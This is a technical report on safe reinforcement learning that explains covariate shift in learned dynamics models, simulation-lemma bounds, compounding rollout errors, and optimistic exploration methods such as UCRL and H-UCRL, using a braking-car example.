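# Optimistic exploration in safe reinforcement learning and the covariate shift it creates

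## Safe learning in an unknown system, and what covariate shift means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, gets better at a task by trial and error. It has no correct answers to copy, so it tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and adjusts. A failed attempt in a simulator only uses computing time, but on a physical machine it can wreck the machine or injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning therefore studies how an agent can improve while staying within a stated limit on harm. In many methods the agent explores optimistically, which means it tries behaviour whose results it cannot yet predict well because they might turn out to be good. This exploration leads it into situations unlike those in its data, where its predictions are supported by the least data and a mistake could do damage.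 Statisticians call this kind of change in a model's inputs covariate shift.

### Reward, cost and a budget

The system is always in some *state*, which for a drone might be its height and velocity. The agent picks an *action* and the system moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is a run of steps, after which the system goes back to a starting state. Every step yields a *reward*, which the agent should make large. In the safe version of the problem, each step also yields a *cost*, which represents danger or damage.

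The standard way to put the two together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it for episodes of $T$ steps:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $f$ is the rule for how the system moves, $J_r$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_c$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. The framework is older than its use in robotics. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

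If the cost were folded into the reward as a penalty, a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm. A separate budget prevents this, which *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to prefer the CMDP. But the budget limits only the *expected* total, so in a noisy system a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it in an unlucky episode. Some work on robots sets a stricter requirement, that the state stay inside a safe region at every moment with high probability.

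As written above, the limit applies to the policy that the agent ends up with. Vignola and colleagues point out that many CMDP algorithms are safe only in this sense and may break the limit on the way there. Safe exploration demands that the policy $\pi_n$ of every episode $n$ satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d \quad \text{for all } n.$$

This problem is much harder because the agent can no longer learn what is dangerous by trying it. It also requires prior knowledge. Without assumptions about the system, nobody can certify even the first policy as safe, and Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed in that case. They therefore assume that at least one policy stays within the budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that is possible at the outset. Wendl and colleagues similarly assume a safe policy prior, which is a cautious policy, available before learning starts,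 that stays within the budget. It might come from old data or from a simulator with a known bound on how far it differs from the real system.

### A braking example

In this report's running example, a car approaches an obstacle and must stop within 11 m of the point where it starts to brake. In each episode, the learner chooses one approach speed $v$, in whole metres per second from 1 to 6. The reward is $v$, the cost is the stopping distance, and the budget is 11 m. The true stopping distance is $0.4v^2$, but the learner does not know this formula. It has two noise-free measurements, at $v = 1$ and $v = 2$.

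| Speed (m/s) | True stopping distance (m) | Within 11 m? | In the learner's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.6 | yes | no |
| 4 | 6.4 | yes | no |
| 5 | 10.0 | yes | no |
| 6 | 14.4 | no | no |

The best safe speed is 5. A learner that tries 6 has failed, no matter how much it learns from the attempt. Driving at 1 or 2 is safe, and either can serve as the safe policy prior.

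Driving at 2 forever is safe as well, and a poor result. *Regret* puts a number on how poor. It compares the reward that the learner collects with the reward of the best policy that respects the limit, $\pi^*$. Cumulative regret adds up the gap over all $N$ episodes:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( J_r(\pi^*, f) - J_r(\pi_n, f) \big)$$

Simple regret measures only the final policy's gap. Suppose the car drives at 2 for nine episodes and at 5 in the tenth, and its final policy is to drive at 5. Its cumulative regret is 27, because it lost 3 in each of the first nine episodes, but its simple regret is zero.

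The choice of regret measure affects how one judges an algorithm. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method stays safe during learning and reaches a near-optimal policy in finite time, which is a guarantee on simple regret. Wendl and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *ActSafe*, object that such a method may perform badly for as long as it explores, and they bound cumulative regret instead. Their objection seems fair for a robot that has to do useful work while it learns, but it matters less for one that gets a separate training period. The usual aim is for cumulative regret to grow more slowly than $N$, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

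### Dynamics models and their error bars

To plan, the learner needs some idea of what its actions will do. The papers on continuous systems write the true dynamics as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $f$ is a fixed but unknown function, and $\omega_t$ is random noise that averages to zero. A *dynamics model* is a learned stand-in for $f$. The models that matter here give two things for every state and action: a mean prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an error bar $\sigma_n(s,a)$, both computed from the data available at episode $n$.

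The error bar should measure only the uncertainty that more data can reduce. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) calls this *epistemic* uncertainty and separates it from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the system itself. For a drone, random gusts are noise that more flights will not remove, but a few low flights will reduce uncertainty about how it behaves close to the ground. The distinction matters for exploration because an agent that cannot tell the two apart may keep returning to a place that is merely noisy. The braking car has no noise, so its uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a second measurement at $v = 2$ would add no information.

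From the mean and the error bar one builds the *set of plausible models*, which contains every function that stays within a multiple $\beta_n$ of the error bar around the mean:

$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The model is *well calibrated* if the true $f$ belongs to this set with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance. Curi and colleagues require this to hold jointly over all states, actions and episodes. This is far stronger than the everyday sense of calibration, in which 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average. Intervals that are right on average over familiar inputs could still be wrong at an unfamiliar input that the agent is about to try. Nearly every safety guarantee for this type of method assumes joint calibration or derives it from assumptions about $f$.

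**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) explains the idea as a filter: before any data there are infinitely many candidate functions, and each observation leaves only those that fit it. A *kernel* $k(z,z')$ fixes how strongly the function's values at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ go together, and so how smooth the candidates are. Given past inputs $Z$ with outcomes $y$, a prior guess $\mu_0$ and noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the mean and the squared error bar have closed formulas:

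$$\mu_n(z) = \mu_0(z) + \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(y - \mu_0(Z))$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z)$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and each past input, the matrix $K$ holds those between the past inputs themselves, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without noise, the mean passes exactly through the data, and the error bar is zero there and widens farther away. For a single noise-free observation and the common kernel $k(z,z') = e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$, the error bar is about 0.80 at distance 1 from the observation and about 0.99 at distance 2, close to its ceiling of 1. The outcomes $y$ do not appear in the second formula, so for a fixed kernel the error bar depends only on where the data lie, and a surprising outcome does not widen it.

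What makes GPs attractive for safety is a theorem. Vignola and colleagues use a version of it in which the model is well calibrated if one sets

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates. The *information gain* $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ observations could provide about the function, and it grows slowly for smooth kernels. The constant $B$ bounds the complexity of $f$, measured by its norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. Someone must supply both $B$ and the kernel before learning begins, and the theorem does not cover cases where either is wrong.

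An *ensemble* is the usual choice when a system has too many dimensions or too much data for a GP. It consists of several neural networks trained on the same task, each from a different random start and often on a different resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and can differ where data are sparse. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) merges their predictions into one bell curve, whose variance is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means. The variance of the means measures the networks' disagreement and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If three networks predict 4, 6 and 8, each with a noise variance of 1, the average noise variance is 1 and the variance of the means is about 2.7.

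No theorem like the one for GPs supports that estimate. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an ensemble because it scales better, and lists the lack of a calibration guarantee as the disadvantage. Curi and colleagues also note that neural networks are not calibrated in general, though one can adjust their error bars afterwards using data. So people often prove results for GPs but use other models on large problems.

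### What covariate shift is

A learned model maps an input $x$ to an output $y$. For a dynamics model, the input is a state and an action, and the output is the next state. Textbook theory assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. *Covariate shift* means that the input distribution $p(x)$ changes between training and use, while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between input and output stays the same. The term goes back to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

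In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2008), Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with smoking and lung cancer. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Storkey concludes that if the model of $p(y \mid x)$ is correct, covariate shift makes no difference to its predictions, just as one person's risk does not depend on how much strangers smoke.

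Covariate shift causes prediction errors partly because some models are too simple. The best-fitting straight line differs from one stretch of a curve to another, so it depends on where the inputs fall. The remaining errors come from finite data, and no choice of model removes them. A flexible model may be able to represent the truth everywhere but still have too little data in the new region to determine it there. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats where a particular model is competent as a separate question from whether the inputs have shifted. A model can fail on a rare input even without a shift, but a shift makes such inputs more common.

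Covariate shift describes physical systems well. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the natural assumption where $x$ causes $y$, and a state and an action do cause the next state. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a drone that must learn to land fast. Near the ground, the air pushes back on the drone in ways that are hard to model, but the aerodynamics are the same for slow and fast landings. Only the distribution of heights and speeds in the data changes, and the drone causes that change by choosing which landings to attempt.

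The definition no longer applies when the relation itself changes, which the literature calls *concept shift*. Wear can cause this. Sinha and colleagues warn that slowly degrading actuators can make a learned dynamics model dangerously inaccurate. Weather is another cause. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) writes the dynamics as $f_E(s,a)$, where $E$ stands for outside factors such as wind gusts, so a different $E$ means a different function. Other agents can have the same effect. In a simulation in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a robot that had learned to coordinate with one range of partners then met others who responded to it in new ways. All three learning algorithms in the comparison dropped in performance at the switch.

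Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as input. If the robot measures the wind and feeds it to the model, a windy day gives new inputs to an unchanged law, so the problem is covariate shift. If the robot does not measure the wind, the same change is concept shift. Liu and colleagues test a pendulum in wind, which still fits their definition of covariate shift because the wind's force follows a fixed drag law based on the pendulum's motion.

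The distinction matters in practice because old data can fail in different ways. Suppose rain raised the car's stopping distance to $0.6v^2$. At $v = 2$ it would need 2.4 m, but a noise-free GP fitted on the dry road would still predict 1.6 m with an error bar of zero. Under covariate shift, the old measurements remain correct but were taken at different inputs from those where predictions are now needed. The example covers only this case, so the road stays dry, the brakes do not wear, and $0.4v^2$ holds at every speed. The car has measurements at speeds 1 and 2, and its target speed is 5.

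## How a learner's own choices shift the inputs its model must predict

The braking car can get the measurements it lacks only from its own driving. This is the normal situation for a learner with a dynamics model. It works in a loop:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_n$ in the real system and record every state, action and next state.
2. Fit the dynamics model to all the records so far.
3. Search for a policy that earns more reward in the model.
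4. Run that policy as $\pi_{n+1}$, and start again.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, treat this as a general recipe that covers several earlier algorithms. The inputs shift because the learner is searching for a better policy. A policy that visited the same states as $\pi_n$ and took the same actions would earn the same reward, so a better policy has to behave differently, which gives the model inputs that are rare in its data or missing from it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter. An engineer fits a model to flights close to a desired trajectory, for instance by watching an expert, and the policy computed from that model takes the helicopter into states that the model predicts badly.

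The loop also means that the learner's measurements are no longer independent draws, because it picks each input in light of earlier outcomes. This effect is separate from the movement of the inputs, and either can occur alone. A test driver who works through a fixed schedule of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s moves the inputs without reacting to any outcome. A learner can also react to outcomes while staying at a single speed. Suppose the car's measurements have an error of +1 m or −1 m with equal probability. If the first reading is too long, the learner stops measuring, and if it is too short, the learner measures again and takes the average. Half the time its error is +1 m, and the other half its error averages −0.5 m, so its estimate is on average 0.25 m too long, even though every reading was unbiased and the speed never changed. Error bars designed for independent draws do not account for this.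 The two effects together make up *feedback covariate shift*, and optimistic methods depend on confidence bounds that stay valid for data the learner chose itself.

### From one-step error to error in the total

Training a model reduces its error in predicting the next state, but the learner needs to know how far the model's estimate of a policy's total reward is from the truth. The *simulation lemma* relates these two errors. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit the lemma's first proof to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

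Authors usually state the lemma for a process without a fixed end, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the episode length, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps. Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the true probabilities of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's version. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

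$$|J(\pi,P) - J(\pi,\hat P)| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between $P$ and $\hat P$ at any state and action, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the predicted reward. The horizon is squared because one wrong step can lose all the remaining reward, up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and there are about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which this can happen.

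The bound is looser than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all there is. They prove a version that no one can improve without further assumptions. For $R_{\max} = 1$ it reads

$$|J(\pi,P) - J(\pi,\hat P)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

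With $\gamma = 0.99$ and exact rewards, no policy can earn more than 100. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the old bound is 49.5 and the new one is 33.1. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the old bound is 247.5, which rules out nothing because the error cannot exceed 100, and the new one is 71.2. Even under the new bound, which is tight, a model that misplaces 2.5% of the probability at each step can be wrong by most of the maximum return.

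Both versions use the worst error at any state and action, so they involve no average at all. Luo and colleagues object that nobody can easily check such a quantity, because the training loss is an average over the data. An averaged form exists too. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the gap as the expected discounted sum of one-step errors along trajectories of $\pi$ in the real system. In the first bound, one may therefore replace $\varepsilon$ by

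$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\,\big\|P(\cdot\mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ visits, with later steps discounted.

This requirement on the model is weaker, but the learner cannot check it in time. It needs the average error under $d^{\pi_{n+1}}$ before it runs the new policy, and its data come from $d^{\pi_n}$. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses a variant that averages over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the learned model. The learner can compute that distribution without acting, although it still does not know the true outcomes there. The paper's regret bound includes this average for both the truly best policy and the policy that is best in the model. Data from good behaviour alone are therefore insufficient, since the model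 must also be accurate wherever the second policy goes.

### Splitting the error into model error and policy change

A second form of the lemma uses only quantities that the learner can estimate or control. Janner and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi,P) \ge J(\pi,\hat P) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{4R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

$\varepsilon_m$ is the model's average error on the states that the *data-collecting* policy visits, taken at the worst time step, and can be estimated from held-out data. $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of the new and old policies. Both use total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ distance. Luo and colleagues give a similar result using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimises. Their result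 also contains the square of the horizon.

The policy term makes the bound uninformative unless the new policy is very close to the old one. If the model has no error on the training distribution, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the policies differ by $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.01$, roughly one action in a hundred, the bound allows a gap of $400 R_{\max}$, but the largest possible discounted total is only $100 R_{\max}$. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below 0.0025. It is therefore uninformative in the braking example, where switching from "always 2" to either "always 3" or "always 6" gives a total variation distance of 1. The bound assumes nothing about smoothness, so it treats small and large steps alike.

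Janner and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical bound is too pessimistic, and they tested by how much. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept optimising the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error under each later policy. The error grew as the policies diverged, but it grew more slowly when the model had more data. Learned models therefore generalise to policies close to the one that produced their data, which the bound does not account for. This is only partly reassuring for a safety limit, because a model with a low average error can still have a large error on particular inputs.

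### Why errors compound

To predict further ahead, a model takes its own prediction as the next input. Such a chain is called a *rollout*. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\eta$, and the system stretches an existing error by a factor of at most $L$, its Lipschitz constant. The accumulated error then satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \eta$, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \eta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

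With $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 50$, the limit is about 0.1 for $L = 0.9$ and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, likewise concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics shrink them.

The policy can also amplify errors, because in a rollout it acts on the predicted state and may choose a different action than it would in reality. The bound for deterministic systems in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) therefore requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ measures how sharply the system reacts to its inputs and $L_\pi$ how sharply the policy reacts to the state. A system with $L_f = 0.9$ would otherwise damp errors, but a policy with $L_\pi = 0.5$ raises the factor $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to 1.35, so errors can grow.

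Compounding errors also cause covariate shift, because after a few steps the model may predict a state that no real trajectory contains. This can happen without a new policy. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, fed a learned model the same actions that a car had taken in the real environment, and the error in predicted reward still rose with the length of the rollout. The model also overestimated the probability of extreme penalties, such as those for collisions and leaving the road. Overestimating penalties is less dangerous than underestimating them, but nothing ensures that the model will still err in that direction after an optimiser has used it to search for the best policy.

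### Why an optimiser finds the errors in its favour

An optimiser compares many policies by their predicted totals and keeps the highest. A policy can come first because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the model independently overrates or underrates each with equal probability. The winner then has a 99.9% chance of being overrated, because it is underrated only if the model underrates all ten.

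This is *model exploitation*, and covariate shift makes it worse. Ross and Bagnell describe how the model can badly underestimate the cost where it has little data, and how the optimiser then steers the policy there. The new inputs are therefore not representative of the possible inputs, because the search favours those whose cost the model underestimates.

In the braking example, a straight line fits both measurements exactly. Its formula is $1.2v - 0.8$.

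| Speed (m/s) | Predicted distance (m) | True distance (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 8.0 |

The error equals $0.4(v-1)(v-2)$, so it is zero at the data and grows roughly with the square of the distance from them. The learner picks the highest available speed whose predicted distance is at most 11 m. That speed is 6, for which the model predicts 6.4 m but the car needs 14.4 m. Because reward rises with speed, the learner has chosen the option farthest from the data, where the error is largest. The training error was zero throughout, so it could not reveal the problem.

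If such a mistake affected only reward, it would largely correct itself. The learner would try the overrated policy, earn less than the model predicted, add the result to its data and rate that policy lower next time. It would lose one episode's worth of reward. The learner discovers an underestimated cost in the same way, but only after the harm has happened, and if the car is wrecked, the learner cannot run another episode.

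Good policies also tend to lie close to the limit. Driving faster or carrying more load often brings both more reward and more danger, so the best permitted policy uses most of its budget. A careful learner has little data in that region. An error there matters when it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the limit. The line is wrong by 4.8 m at speed 5, but this does no harm because 5.2 m and 10.0 m are both within budget. At speed 6, the prediction and the truth fall on opposite sides of the limit.

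The simulation lemma applies to cost as well as reward, so in principle a learner could keep a safety margin as wide as the lemma's bound. With the figures above, that margin would be four times the largest total cost any policy could incur.

### Refitting on the learner's own data

Ross and Bagnell offered an early remedy with a proof. They first analysed a learner that collects data once, from some exploration distribution, then fits a model and computes a policy. Its guarantee worsens with a mismatch factor, the largest density ratio between the inputs the learned policy visits and those in the data, which can be arbitrarily large. Since nobody knows the learned policy in advance, the best choice is often to explore everything uniformly, but a safety limit rules that out.

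Their alternative adapts an imitation-learning method called DAgger, which works in rounds. In each round, half the samples come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy, and the learner refits its model to all the data collected so far. The guarantee then no longer depends on the mismatch factor of the learned policy. It still depends on the factor for the policy one wants to compete with, so the exploration data should cover the states that good policies visit.

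Ross and Bagnell compared the repeated method with a one-off fit on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, which had to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with its nose pointing inwards. The repeated method beat the one-off fit with all three exploration distributions. In each hovering test, the one-off fit did well with only one of them. An older method that used expert flights only in the first round improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of further exploration data.

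The guarantee requires that some model in the chosen class fit the combined data well. Talvitie, in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, adds that the planner must be near-optimal, which he says is rarely true in complex problems. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) claimed tighter bounds with less computation. For safety, though, the main difficulty is that the guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence, or a random mixture of the policies, and doesn't limit what any single policy does along the way. In the hovering tests, the experimenters cut short any training flight that strayed too far, which is easy in a simulator, and treated it as an event from which the helicopter would have to recover.

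Refitting the model after every episode lets the braking car recover its reward. After the learner tries speed 6 and the car takes 14.4 m to stop, the best-fitting line through the three points predicts 11.3 m at speed 5. That is over the 11 m limit, so the learner drops to 4. Adding that measurement lowers the prediction for speed 5 to 10.6 m, and the learner moves to 5 and stays there. It finds the best safe speed by its third episode, but it overran the limit by 3.4 m in its first.

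Smaller steps would have helped, though partly by luck. If the car could raise its speed by only 1 m/s per episode, the line fitted to speeds 1 to 5 would predict 11.6 m at speed 6, and the car would stay at 5 without a violation. With a budget of 12 m, the same car would have gone on to 6 and failed.

### Short rollouts, and the return of long ones

Janner and colleagues tried to limit compounding model error instead. Their method starts from a recorded real state, runs the current policy in the model for only $k$ steps, and repeats this many times to produce training data. Taken literally, their bound for this scheme favours $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. It supports a positive $k$ only when they use a low enough estimate of the model's error under the new policy.

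On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On a simulated one-legged hopper, a schedule that lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps worked best, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Predicted and real returns on the hopper agreed closely, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, so the policy apparently was not exploiting the model's errors.

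Short rollouts keep the states close to real ones, but they help less with new actions. Even at a real starting state, a policy can choose an action that the data do not contain, so the first prediction may be wrong. The braking car makes one decision per episode, so its rollout is as short as possible, yet the prediction is still off by 8 m.

Later work has questioned whether rollout length is the right thing to restrict. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed length with an estimate of where the model is reliable. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, routinely use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. They learn from a fixed dataset and drop the usual penalty for leaving it. They favor long rollouts because such learners estimate total reward by adding $H$ predicted rewards to a learned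 guess for everything after that, weighted by $\gamma^H$. The guess tends to be too high for actions outside the data, and longer rollouts give it less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

Ni and colleagues limit compounding errors by stopping a rollout once the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, and they add normalisation inside the networks. Over 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading cautious methods and set new best results on 7, while versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. These results are good evidence against a general rule that rollouts must be short, but weaker evidence for safe exploration, because the data were fixed, the scores measured reward, and the cut-off works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong.

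Studies of *world models*, which are learned dynamics models that often predict from images, suggest a similar conclusion. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), on robot control, found that longer imagined rollouts gave better policies within the range it tested. A comparison model in the study began to deviate substantially at step 50, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three sample trajectories from one benchmark. The usable rollout length therefore depends heavily on how the model is trained. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews countermeasures and concludes that several help but none removes the problem.

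One countermeasure is to predict several steps in a single pass, which shortens the chain of predictions. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) argues that this enlarges the space of actions without making the predictions more reliable. The model's input becomes a whole sequence of actions, and there are far more sequences than single actions, so a new policy is more likely to produce one that is missing from the training data.

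## How optimism directs exploration and corrects model error

Refitting a model and shortening its rollouts both limit the damage from the shift in inputs. Optimism instead uses the shift, sending the learner to inputs where the model is uncertain and the reward might be high. The argument for optimism is that underrating a policy is a harder error to correct than overrating one. When a model overrates a policy, the learner tries it and discovers the error, as the braking car did at speed 6. But a learner that trusts the model's predictions never runs a policy the model underrates, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Researchers first worked out this argument for problems without a safety limit, where the worst result of a bad trial is one poor episode.

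### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on each trip. Route A gives a known reward of 0.5. Route B gives 0.8, but the robot's model estimates it at 0.3, with an error bar from 0 to 1. A *greedy* learner, which plans with its best estimate, always takes A and earns 0.3 less per trip than it would on B, or 30 less over 100 trips. Its estimate for B stays at 0.3 because it never collects data there. An optimistic learner ranks each route by the top of its error bar, so it compares 0.5 with 1 and takes B on the first trip. If the rewards have no noise, that trip corrects its estimate to 0.8 and it keeps taking B, so it earns the higher reward on every trip.

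Optimism leads to some loss when B is truly worse than A. If B's payoff is 0.2, the optimistic learner loses 0.3 on its first trip and then returns to A for good. Noise increases this loss. Suppose that after $n$ trips the error bar extends $1/\sqrt n$ on either side of the average payoff, and the average is exactly 0.2. The learner keeps taking B until $0.2 + 1/\sqrt n$ falls below 0.5, which takes 12 trips and results in a total loss of 3.6. The loss then stops growing, whereas the greedy learner's loss in the first case grows with every trip.

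Curi and colleagues show the same failure with a Gaussian process that models performance as a function of one policy parameter. The greedy learner finds a parameter value that scores better than the model's prior guess of zero and keeps trying it, although much better values exist. A learner that adds an error bar to the estimate comes close to the best value after a few trials.

### From UCRL to H-UCRL

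Optimism came to reinforcement learning from *multi-armed bandits*, which are problems like the two routes, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner extended the idea to sequences of decisions in 2006 with an algorithm named UCRL, for upper-confidence reinforcement learning. They published a stronger version with Thomas Jaksch in 2010. In each episode, the learner picks a policy and a plausible model together:

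$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \max_{\tilde f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J(\pi, \tilde f)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of plausible models at episode $n$, and $J(\pi,\tilde f)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ would earn if $\tilde f$ were the true model. After every episode the learner recomputes the set, which usually shrinks.

UCRL handles *tabular* problems, which have a finite list of $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting error bar: after $m$ visits to a state and action, the $L_1$ distance between estimated and true probabilities is at most about $\sqrt{S\ln(m/\delta)/m}$. The learner can then easily find the most favourable model by taking each state and action in turn and shifting probability towards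 the most valuable next state. Suppose three possible next states are worth 10, 5 and 0, their estimated probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the $L_1$ distance is at most 0.2. The most favourable plausible model moves 0.1 of probability from the worst state to the best, which raises the expected value from 4.5 to 5.5.

Over $N$ episodes of $T$ steps, UCRL's regret grows no faster than $ST\sqrt{A\,NT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound, so the average regret per episode falls towards zero.

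Counting does not work for a robot, whose position and velocity are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. The plausible set becomes an infinite family of functions, and nobody has a general method for searching it jointly with the policies. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan analysed an optimistic algorithm for continuous systems in 2019 but acknowledged that nobody could implement it. Curi and colleagues proposed a version that people can run, H-UCRL, where the H stands for "hallucinated". They write every candidate model as

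$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu_n(s,a) + \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\,\eta(s), \qquad \eta(s) \in [-1,1]^{d_x}.$$

The function $\eta$ returns one number for each of the $d_x$ state coordinates. A value of $+1$ puts that coordinate of the next state at the top of its error bar, $-1$ puts it at the bottom, and 0 leaves it at the mean prediction. The planning problem becomes

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \max_{\eta}\; J\big(\pi,\; \mu_n + \beta_n\sigma_n\eta\big).$$

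The change helps because $\eta$, like a policy, maps a state to a few bounded numbers. It could also take the action as input, but a deterministic policy already determines the action from the state. The planner can therefore treat the outputs of $\eta$ as extra controls in a simulated system. The dynamics of this system are known, since $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ can be computed at any input, so any solver for greedy planning also works here. On the real system, the learner executes only the actions from $\pi$. The extra controls are a hallucination in the sense that the learner plans as if it could choose which plausible next state occurs.

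The learner can use the extra controls to choose a favorable next state, but only within the model's error bars. The controls have almost no effect near the data, where the error bars are narrow, but can move the predicted state a long way in regions far from the data. The method needs only one-step error bars, because the planner builds an optimistic trajectory by applying them again at each predicted state.

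The new problem is still hard to solve. Solvers for nonlinear systems usually find a good plan, but the theory assumes they find the best one. The number of controls also grows by $d_x$, from 6 to 23 for a simulated running robot with 17 state coordinates. Curi and colleagues search only over functions $\eta$ that vary smoothly with the state, and their proof that this restriction loses nothing requires error bars that never shrink to zero.

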